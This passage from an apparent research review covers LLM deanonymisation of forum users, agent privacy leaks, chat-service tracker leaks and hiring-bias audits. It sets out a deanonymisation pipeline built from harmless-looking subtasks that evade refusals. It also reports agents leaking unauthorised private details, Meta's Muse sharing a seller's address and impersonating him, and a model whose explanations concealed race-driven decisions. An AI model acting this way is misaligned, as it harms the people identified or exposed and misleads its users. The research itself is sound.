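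Mireshghallah and Li also classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection for conversations, and less than 8% with inference, leaks by agents or the gathering of public facts. This count measures researchers' attention, not how many people each kind of incident affects, so it can't establish their view that researchers have neglected the most pressing harms. Several teams have since tested inference and agents directly.

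### Identifying people from what they write

Suppose someone posts in a forum for people with diabetes, praises Portland's food carts and complains about night shifts on a hospital ward. They haven't stated their illness, city or job, but a reader could guess all three. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. A skilled investigator could have made the same inferences, but the models could make them cheaply enough to profile a great many people.

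Inferring a few of a person's traits may not reveal who they are, because thousands of people may share those traits. In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

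A separate test measured how much language models add to older methods. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model first extracted identifying details from each person's text, and a search found the accounts with the most similar details. A model then compared the leading candidates and chose one or none. Finally, the researchers used a confidence score to decide which matches to accept. A stricter threshold gives fewer matches, but a higher share of them are correct.

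Recall is the share of people with a matching account whom a method correctly identifies. At 99% precision, a method adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymised Netflix ratings had a recall of 0.1%. Using language models for extraction and search raised recall to 4.4%, and the full method reached 45.1%.

Some of these posts may have been in the models' training data, which would make part of the result another case of memorisation. Lermen and colleagues can't rule this out. However, recall at 99% precision rose from 36% to 45% when they had the model reason for longer, which would be surprising if the model were only reproducing memorised answers.

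A bigger limitation is that the test subjects hadn't tried to hide their identities. Even after researchers remove the link, posts by people who link to their LinkedIn page probably reveal more than posts by people who want to stay anonymous. A smaller test involved people with some protection, 125 scientists whose interviews about their use of AI Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The researchers ran their agent on the interviews of 33 who had discussed their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but couldn't check with certainty.

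The method also matched far fewer people when they had revealed less. In a test that used only opinions about films, it matched 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Precision also falls when few of the targets have a match to find. In the main matching test, every LinkedIn profile had a matching account. An attacker who starts with random pseudonyms can't assume this, because many of the people behind them won't be in whatever list of names the attacker has. Let π be the share of targets who have a match. Among those targets, let *t* be the share the method identifies correctly and *m* the share it matches to the wrong person. Let *f* be the share of targets without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Then:

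Precision = π*t* / (π*t* + π*m* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose *t* is 45% and both *m* and *f* are 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 45/46, or about 98%. If only one target in 100 has a match, then among 10,000 targets the method names 45 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so precision falls to 31%. Most of the people it names would be the wrong people, which matters if the attacker wants to harass or arrest someone.

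An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit accounts that they had split in two. They estimated that a version of their method would still find at least 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. To achieve this, the method could wrongly name someone for at most about one in a million people without a match. The researchers tested only about 5,000 such people, so the estimate is a large extrapolation.

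None of the remedies is very strong. Forums can limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying, which makes it harder to search through large numbers of accounts but does little to protect one person whose posts are public. AI companies can monitor for requests to identify people, or train models to refuse them. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because the identification method consists of tasks that look harmless separately, such as summarising a profile or ranking search results. Software that rewrites text to remove personal clues tends to leave some behind. An organisation can withhold interviews it hasn't yet released, but people can't take back years of forum posts.

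The person who runs the search could most easily prevent this harm, so on the narrow view of alignment it is misuse. On the broad view, the model fails the third parties it identifies. But a model that sees only a request to summarise some posts may have no way to tell what the summary is for. If it can't tell, this isn't misalignment by Dung's test, which is whether the system could have done better. The institutional view is stronger here, because forums and publishers decide how much text strangers can collect. This lets them reduce the harm, though they can't stop a determined stalker.

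### Whether agents keep information in its setting

An agent can send private information to the wrong person without anyone intending it. Researchers can identify such violations using contextual integrity, a framework that describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared (*PrivacyFlow*, 2026). Changing one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, a job applicant may tell a recruiter about an old conviction so that the company can do a background check. If the recruiter then forwards this information to the applicant's future manager, the change of recipient violates the applicant's privacy.

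In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a similar case. A recruiting coordinator asks an agent to email an engineering manager an update on job candidates. The files the agent needs include a note that one candidate disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour. The manager isn't authorised to see the note, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included it in its email.

The full test has 936 tasks across 11 applications, such as email, calendars and WhatsApp. For each task, the researchers drew up a list of details that the agent should withhold. A detail qualified only if sharing it would break a relevant privacy law and if a model judged it private while playing people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The agents didn't see the list. All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, but they differed greatly in how often they leaked something. These are six of the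 12:

| Model | Agent software | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't show how often agents leak in everyday use, because the researchers reworded ordinary requests to make leaks more likely and kept only tasks on which another agent had leaked. In the recruiting task, for example, the user asked for the "source wording" of anything that affected a candidate's standing, which comes close to asking for the note. The results fall somewhere between capability and propensity, since nobody told the agents to leak but the tasks were selected for producing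 leaks. Using an OpenAI model to select them may also have made the test harder for some agents than for others.

People disagree about whether some of these disclosures count as leaks. A human reviewer checked a sample of the details that the test marked as private and agreed with 94% of the labels, but thought that an agent could reasonably tell hotel staff about a guest's preferences. Agents leaked personal preferences 85% of the time on average, one of the highest rates for any type of detail, compared with 17% for credit-card details. Some of that gap may come from agents sharing things that many people wouldn't mind sharing.

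An earlier study, *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), found a similar pattern with simpler requests. It tested 15 agents on 117 tasks in a simulated set of personal apps. In one task, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, but the shopping list also contains personal items. The agents leaked private information in 68% of cases on average, though the researchers had again searched for tasks that caused leaks.

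Goel and Gurevych also found that agents could do the work without leaking. Claude Opus 4.7 shared everything it was supposed to in 81% of tasks and leaked in 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 97% of tasks but leaked in 98%. An agent can appear careful by refusing tasks. One agent refused 42% of them, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused fewer than 2%. Three lightweight fixes cut the leak rate by 33 to 36 percentage points on tasks that agents attempted, and also improved the agents' work.

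If such small changes help this much, the agents could probably have avoided many of the leaks. That supports the broad view, which counts an agent as misaligned if it could have withheld the leaked detail but its training rewarded complete answers. On the narrow view, the agent may simply have misjudged how much the user wanted to share. Guo and colleagues found that the same model leaked less often in some agent software than in others, so the company that builds the software is also partly responsible.

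It can be hard to tell what a user has allowed an agent to do, as a case in September 2026 shows. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and turned on Muse, Meta's new agent. Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and messaged that he was there, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know about the visit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

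Robb said he had entered the address as a pickup location but hadn't given Muse permission to share it. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that Robb attributed the episode to a standing message setting and had expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited. Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) notes that, soon after the incident, Meta was investigating and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

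If Muse took the setting as permission to share the address, then on the narrow view it misunderstood what Robb wanted. The message that he was at home is harder to explain as a mistake about permission. Whatever Muse was trying to do, Meta could have prevented the visit by having it ask Robb before it sent anyone an address. But an agent that asks about everything saves its user little time, and users who get too many requests may approve them without reading them.

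Confirmation works less well when information travels slowly through several systems. Many chatbots have a memory feature that stores facts from one conversation and adds them to later ones. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer survivor in a country where people can legally withhold an old diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return. Later, they ask the same chatbot to help with an insurance form, and it drafts answers that mention regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break. The form never mentions cancer, but the insurer's software gives the person a higher risk rating.

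KC and colleagues argue that each step here could be lawful, so a regulator who checked one company at a time would find nothing wrong. The survivor could have turned memory off or edited the form, but only if they had noticed what the answers implied. The chatbot's developer is better placed to prevent the harm. It could store the setting in which a user shared a fact and use the fact only in similar settings. The example is hypothetical, and KC and colleagues don't estimate how often anything like it happens. Protecting privacy is harder in group conversations, where a message has to be appropriate for everyone who reads it. *PrivacyFlow* cites research that found assistants leak substantially more private information in these conversations.

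### Leaks from chat services

Some conversations leak without any fault in the model. Many commercial websites include trackers, which are small programs from advertising and analytics companies that report what visitors do. Trackers commonly record a page's title, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's website. Chat services often give each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises what the user asked about, so a tracker on that page can reveal the topic.

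In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested whether 42 chat platforms leaked users' conversations to trackers in May 2026. They opened free accounts and typed the same prompts into each general-purpose service. For the 17 services that specialise in health, law or education, they wrote prompts on subjects such as anxiety and immigration status. They recorded everything the pages sent out and found that 21 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word.

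You.com, for example, put the prompt in the page's web address, which trackers read. On some other sites, a Microsoft tool that lets website owners replay visitors' sessions copied the text from the page. Of the 21 platforms, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and on 15 of them a single company received both the email address and something from the conversation. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the email address and the conversation's title to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

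The audit shows that these companies received the data, but not whether they read it or used it for advertising. Bekos and colleagues accepted tracking wherever a site asked and tested only from the eastern United States, so people who refuse tracking or live elsewhere may be better protected. The share of platforms that leaked data also doesn't measure the share of users affected, since a small legal chatbot counts as much as ChatGPT.

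The fixes are simpler than retraining a model. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had collected conversation titles before the researchers submitted their paper, and TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings after they reported the problem. Services could also write vaguer titles or use analytics software that ignores the content of conversations. Users can block trackers in their browsers if they know they need to. Several platforms stated in their privacy notices that they didn't sell or share data for targeted advertising, even while advertising trackers were collecting titles.

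Conversations can also leak when users share them through web links, because search engines may list the linked pages. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that at least 200 shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude appeared in Google's results in July 2026, some with résumés and health details. Staunstrup (2026), in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, puts the number in the thousands and reports that Anthropic has fixed the problem. OpenAI, Meta and Grok had similar problems earlier, and Mireshghallah and Li count more than 370,000 exposed conversations from Grok alone.

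Someone who sends a link to a friend has agreed to let the friend read the conversation, but not to let strangers find it by searching. The agent tests check for the same kind of disclosure to an unintended recipient, but here the service's design causes it. The company can keep shared pages out of search results or make links expire. A warning beside the share button helps less, because it relies on every user reading it.

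An unprotected store of files can expose far more people at once. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, had left such a store open to anyone on the internet. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that criminals copied any of the files. 302.ai could have prevented the exposure with ordinary access controls, whichever models its customers were using.

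Outsiders rarely find out about such leaks. To detect them, the security researcher HD Moore and his team put about two million fake secrets, such as passwords, into prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. They sent each secret only once, to a single provider, so if anyone tried to use it, they could tell where it had leaked. Faisal (2026) reports in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that the test revealed that attackers had breached three providers without the companies knowing, and that some resellers of AI services were recording prompts. The method can miss leaks, because a thief may never try a stolen secret. It works best for passwords and keys, since a stolen medical history can't be used to log in to anything.

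### How long companies keep conversations

Companies can leak only the conversations they still have, and by October 2025 the main chat services kept many for months or years. Mireshghallah and Li found that all the major providers also used consumers' conversations for training by default. Anthropic had been an exception until September 2025, when it began using them unless people opted out and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who didn't. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default. Business customers generally had stronger protection.

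Even when users had opted out of training, OpenAI could train on a whole conversation if they clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Anthropic could keep conversations with such feedback for up to ten years. Courts can also overrule both the company and the user. In May 2025, during a lawsuit by the New York Times, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' conversations, including ones they had deleted. OpenAI has said that this requirement stopped applying to new conversations in September 2025.

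Whether long storage is itself a privacy loss depends on what users expected. Someone who knows that a company may train on their conversations and doesn't mind has lost little. Mireshghallah and Li argue that many people haven't made such a choice, because companies turn data collection on by default and make it hard to turn off. Companies have a reason to do this, since real conversations help them improve their models and catch abuse. But a later model trained on those conversations may memorise something private.

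A chat company could ask users before training on their conversations, delete those conversations sooner, and process more data on the user's own device. These changes would reduce the harm from breaches and court orders as well as from training. Users can opt out only for themselves, but regulators can change the default for everyone, and European authorities can fine companies that process data unlawfully.

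These cases support the institutional view more clearly than the agent tests do. Even if a model did exactly what its users wanted, the page it runs on would still have trackers and the company would still store its conversations. Under the narrow view, these cases are also not misalignment. Under the broad view, they could count as misalignment only if the whole chat service were treated as the AI system, and then an unlocked file store would count as misaligned too.

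## Whether alignment training removes racial and gender bias

Developers use post-training partly to stop models from treating people differently by race or sex. Ouyang and colleagues found that it made no clear difference to social bias in GPT-3. Researchers have since tested dozens of newer models as recruiters, and in most of these tests the models don't favour white men. Many slightly favour women and people with typically Black names. It is much less certain that post-training caused this change. Recent models also still rate people who write in African American English as less employable.

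### The human baseline

Researchers compare these models with human employers, whose biases they have measured with correspondence audits. For one published in 2022, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Among applicants for similar jobs at the same employer in that audit, white-sounding names drew callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) puts the gap at 2.1 points, possibly because its figure is not adjusted for job and employer.

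*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) cites a review of 169 audits from several countries, which found that employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, but gave women 4% more than men. A model that copied the average employer would therefore disadvantage Black applicants, but not women.

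### The audit of 14 models

In an audit published in June 2026, Gao and colleagues followed Kline, Rose and Walters's design to test 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

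GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 of the others it said yes only to the applicant with the white-sounding name, and in 443 it said yes only to the one with the Black-sounding name. The gap is the difference between these two numbers as a share of all pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

If names made no difference, about 698 of the 1,396 split decisions should have gone each way. Chance would rarely shift that number by more than about 40, so 953 is far too many to be luck.

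None of the 13 later models favoured white-sounding names by a detectable margin. For gender, the researchers tested all but one of the models and compared 48,048 pairs for each. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Model | Share of applicants accepted in the race test | Race favoured | Gender favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | White, by 2.12 | Men, by 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |
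| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | No clear gap | Women, by 0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | No clear gap | Women, by 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | No clear gap | Women, by 5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | Black, by 0.37 | No clear gap |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | Black, by 0.40 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | Black, by 0.61 | Women, by 1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | Black, by 0.67 | Women, by 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | Black, by 0.70 | Women, by 0.41 |
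| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | Black, by 1.04 | Women, by 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | Black, by 1.04 | Women, by 0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | Black, by 1.60 | Women, by 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | Black, by 3.01 | Women, by 0.84 |

The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma are weak evidence, because anyone testing this many models should expect an occasional small gap by chance. The other gaps are too large for chance to explain.

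The effect of a gap in percentage points depends on how many people get accepted. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, employers called back so few people that a gap of about 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for white names. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants, so its gap of 2.12 points made white-named applicants only about 2% more likely to get a callback, but it made Black-named applicants roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected. Few employers call back nine applicants in ten, and GPT-3.5 might behave differently if it had to be more selective.

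Gao and colleagues interpret the results as a reversal between generations of models. However, GPT-3.5, from 2023, is the only model in their older generation. The later models also differ a lot from one another. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while its larger Llama 3.3 70B, from the same year, had no clear gap.

### Why other audits get different results

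Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) found biases in GPT-3.5 opposite to those Gao and colleagues found. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, they took the real applications of 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. They changed the names, pronouns and other signs of identity to make eight versions of each, and had models rate every version from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Seven other models mostly showed the same pattern.

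In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with similar white men, white women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women scored 0.38 higher and Black men scored 0.30 lower. These small differences can matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than those of similar white men, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) extends the experiment to four more models. All five favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores.

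Averaging over both genders would hide most of this penalty. Black women scored 0.16 points higher than white women, and Black men scored 0.30 lower than white men, so Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than white applicants on average. Gao and colleagues report race gaps for men and women combined, so a model with no clear race gap in their audit could still disadvantage Black men if it favoured Black women.

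*The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's bias depended on the job. The model gave women lower scores for jobs that mostly men do, and gave people of colour lower scores than white people in fields where most workers are white.

GPT-3.5 favoured different groups in different tests, perhaps because the teams used at least two versions of it and set it different tasks. A score can show a small bias for every applicant, but a yes-or-no decision shows one only when it changes the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues used one résumé for each of ten occupations, so the details of those ten résumés could have affected their results. The amount of material probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave GPT-3.5 the résumés without the interviews. Whatever the reason for the differences, a single GPT-3.5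 result is a poor guide to how models behaved in 2023.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found a much stronger preference for white names, but they tested a different kind of system. Their three models turn text into lists of numbers, which software can use to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They put different names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions and selected the closest 10% for each job. They tested whether each model favoured one group in each of nine occupations. White names did better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names did not do better than white men's in any test.

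Those percentages count tests, so they don't measure how large the gaps were. The researchers also chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the American population, so some of the preference may have been for familiar names. Developers train models like these mainly to match documents, not to give answers that people approve of, so the study is weak evidence about the post-training of chatbots. Its results still matter to applicants because an employer could use such a ranking to decide which résumés to read.

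Tests of newer chatbots also disagree. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports very small race and gender biases in three current models, even when the test used weaker candidates, casual prompts and talk of "culture fit" to provoke bias. The study first confirmed that the models could distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones, so general insensitivity to résumés can't explain the result.

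Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), two researchers at the recruitment company Recruit, varied the wording of job advertisements in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. Across six openly available models, advertisements that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered women's scores, and wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. An audit with only neutral advertisements would have missed both effects, so an employer can't infer from a general audit how a model will treat applicants for its own jobs.

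### Dialect and word associations

Most of these audits signal race with a name, but in 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models Hofmann's team tested described African Americans favourably when a prompt mentioned race, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested their race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

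*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) repeated the test on 19 newer models. Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each with the same content in standard American English and African American English. African American English has its own consistent grammar, in which "he is a careful worker" can be "he a careful worker". The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text.

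All 19 models were less likely to rate the speaker as hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points. They were 77 points less likely to rate the text as professional and 69 points less likely to rate the speaker as educated. In a separate test with names, all 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points, but 18 of the 19 rated them as less self-disciplined.

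Part of the dialect gap may be a judgment about style, since employers often expect formal English in an application. Such an expectation doesn't justify rating the speaker as less intelligent, as 16 of the models did. The size of the gap is less certain, because the hiring question used only 15 pairs of texts, and Törnberg systematically added dialect features to them. Many people who speak African American English would use fewer of these features in an application.

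How an employer uses a model could also affect the size of the gap. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model compares two texts directly, as it might when ranking applicants. The paper does not determine how much such judgments affect the final decisions of real hiring systems.

In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested models for hidden bias by measuring which words they associate with different groups, without asking for opinions about those groups. Bone and colleagues cite the study as evidence that significant biases remain after alignment training. Word associations are less directly related to hiring decisions than judgments about applicants are, so the study is better evidence that stereotypes survive post-training than that they affect who gets hired.

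Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check. Anyone can put two names on the same résumé and compare the scores, but a penalty for dialect is harder to spot. Developers might therefore have trained models until they slightly favoured Black names, without correcting the penalty for dialect. This fits his results, but he didn't test any models before post-training.

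Post-training could make the dialect penalty worse. During training, developers often score a chatbot's answers with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were 4% less accurate at predicting people's preferences for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream English, and often scored the mainstream version higher. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to favor mainstream English too. It would also have little African American English to learn from, since *Dialect vs Demographics* puts it at between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training sets.

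### Whether post-training caused the reversal

Gao and colleagues propose that models learned a preference for white names in pretraining, that post-training later pushed them towards Black names, and that better methods have since brought some of them close to neutral. Their audit can't test this, because it included no models that hadn't been through post-training. GPT-3.5 favoured white names even after post-training, so post-training doesn't always remove such a preference.

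Wang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by comparing ten post-trained models with their pretrained versions. Each model made 70,800 choices between two job candidates, across 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's race, gender and whether they had a disability. The pretrained models chose Black candidates about 2% more often than similar white candidates, and the post-trained models chose them about 10% more often. The preference for women over men rose from about 3% to 13%. Post-training therefore increased existing preferences for Black candidates and women. The pretrained models had no preference for white candidates or men that it could have reversed.

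Post-training also made the models give far more weight to qualifications, which the pretrained models had almost ignored. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that being Black helped a candidate about as much as 0.9 extra years of education before post-training and 1.0 years afterwards, so the effect of race grew only slightly more than the effect of education. One possible explanation is that post-training taught the models to use everything in a résumé, including race, rather than to favour Black candidates in particular.

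Bone and colleagues also compared ten models before and after post-training, but they used names, as Gao and colleagues did. On average, post-training moved the models 1.5 points towards applicants with Black names, but the shift was close to zero without two of the models. Google's Gemma 3 went from favouring white names by 7.1 points to almost no gap, and IBM's Granite 4 went from favouring white names by 6.5 points to favouring Black names by 1.0. Post-training also moved the models 1.1 points towards women, or 0.5 points without one unusual model.

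Gemma and Granite are the best evidence here that post-training can remove a racial bias. But most of the pretrained models in both studies didn't favour white applicants, so the results don't support the idea that models generally learn this preference in pretraining and lose it in post-training. Neither study included GPT-3.5 before its post-training.

The effect may also depend on whether a prompt implies an applicant's race through a name or states it directly. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, favoured Black names by 2 points after pretraining. Bone and colleagues found that this preference disappeared in the first stage of post-training, which trained the model on example answers. When Wang and colleagues stated the candidates' race, they found that post-training had shifted the same model's internal activity in favour of Black candidates. A developer who tested only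 names could conclude that post-training had made Olmo neutral.

Some other groups did worse after post-training. Bone and colleagues found that it lowered older applicants' chances of a callback, relative to younger applicants, by an average of 3.6 points, with a drop in eight of the ten models. In Wang and colleagues' test, the penalty for a disability rose from about 3% to 8%, though the effect of qualifications rose more.

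Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in about 110,000 safety-related conversations used to post-train Olmo 3. Conversations in favour of equal treatment for disabled people were 40% less common than those in favour of equal treatment for racial groups. Perhaps models learn to favour the groups that are defended in their training examples. Testing this would require retraining the model with a different mix of conversations.

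Post-training also made the models agree with each other more. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models would usually choose a competitor. The share of applicants excluded this way rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards, mainly because the models agreed more about qualifications. The rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training can therefore make employers that use different models more likely to reject the same people, even as each model gets better at judging qualifications.

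### Instructions, hidden names and training data

The easiest way to reduce bias is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests with real résumés, the racial gap in interview rates was less than 2 percentage points in the four open models they studied. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small rose to 11 points.

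Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever race or gender gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks found that removing the praise of diversity from Meta's description made little difference. An instruction that works in one prompt may therefore fail after an employer changes the prompt in a seemingly harmless way. In Gaebler and colleagues' audit, telling GPT-3.5 to follow federal guidance on discrimination made little difference.

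Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal racial or gender bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed details indicating the applicant's race or gender. None of its explanations mentioned either trait. An employer could find this bias by comparing the model's decisions on copies of a résumé altered in this way.

On the narrow view of alignment, a misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for these results, because the prompt stated what the employer wanted. But a name might influence a model even if the model's reasoning doesn't represent that influence, much as a recruiter can be biased without realising it.

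Employers can also hide applicants' names so that a model cannot react to them. But Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from real applications hardly changed the rates at which GPT-3.5 selected each group. Some of the remaining gaps may reflect real differences in qualifications. The rest of an application can also reveal race and gender, which the researchers could still predict quite accurately from the edited text.

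Colleges are one such clue. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. An employer could delete colleges too, but Wilson and Caliskan point out that details like these are often relevant to the job. Hiding names also doesn't hide dialect in a cover letter or interview.

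Developers could instead change the training data, by adding more examples about neglected groups or collecting ratings from people who speak African American English so that reward models score it more accurately. However, new training data could create a new bias. In Bone and colleagues' test of Olmo 3, the stage of training that most improved the model's assessment of qualifications also nearly doubled its penalty for older applicants, from 5 to 10 points.

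### Editing a model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. A model represents text as lists of numbers called activations, which change as the text passes through the model's layers. The researchers gave each model invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, then averaged the activations for each group at each layer.

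The difference between the averages for Black and white people gives a direction, *u*, along which the model represents race. The researchers rescaled this direction so that a few highly variable numbers wouldn't dominate it. They then measured how far each group's average lay along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*. When the model read a résumé, they adjusted every activation, *v*, so that it lay exactly at the midpoint:

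*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is how far the activation lies along the direction for race. Suppose its average is 4 for white people and 2 for Black people, so that *b* is 3. An activation at 4.2 moves down by 1.2, and one at 1.9 moves up by 1.1. Both end up at 3, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. The rest of each activation stays the same. The researchers made a similar adjustment for gender.

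This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also reduced the gap between applicants from Black and white colleges, although the researchers hadn't used colleges to find the direction for race. Mistral Small and Gemma 2 lost less than half a point on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, while the two versions of Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. In tests where the models had shown little bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

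The result strengthens the case that the bias counts as misalignment under Dung's test of ability. A small adjustment made the models' decisions fairer with little loss of general ability, so the bias probably didn't come from a lack of skill at reading résumés.

This method requires access to a model's internal activity, so employers that rent a closed model can't use it. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women, using résumés from information technology and no detailed job descriptions. They didn't test whether it reduces the penalty for dialect, which might remain if models treat African American English as a sign of poor education as well as a sign of race.

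### What would settle the cause

A developer could test how post-training affects bias by training several copies of one pretrained model. One copy would get the usual post-training, another would get the same training without any conversations about race or gender, and a third would learn only to follow instructions. Researchers would then audit the original and all the copies by varying names, stated race and dialect in prompts that ask for either yes-or-no decisions or scores. The developer would need to repeat each kind of training several times, because chance differences in training could produce small gaps in the results.
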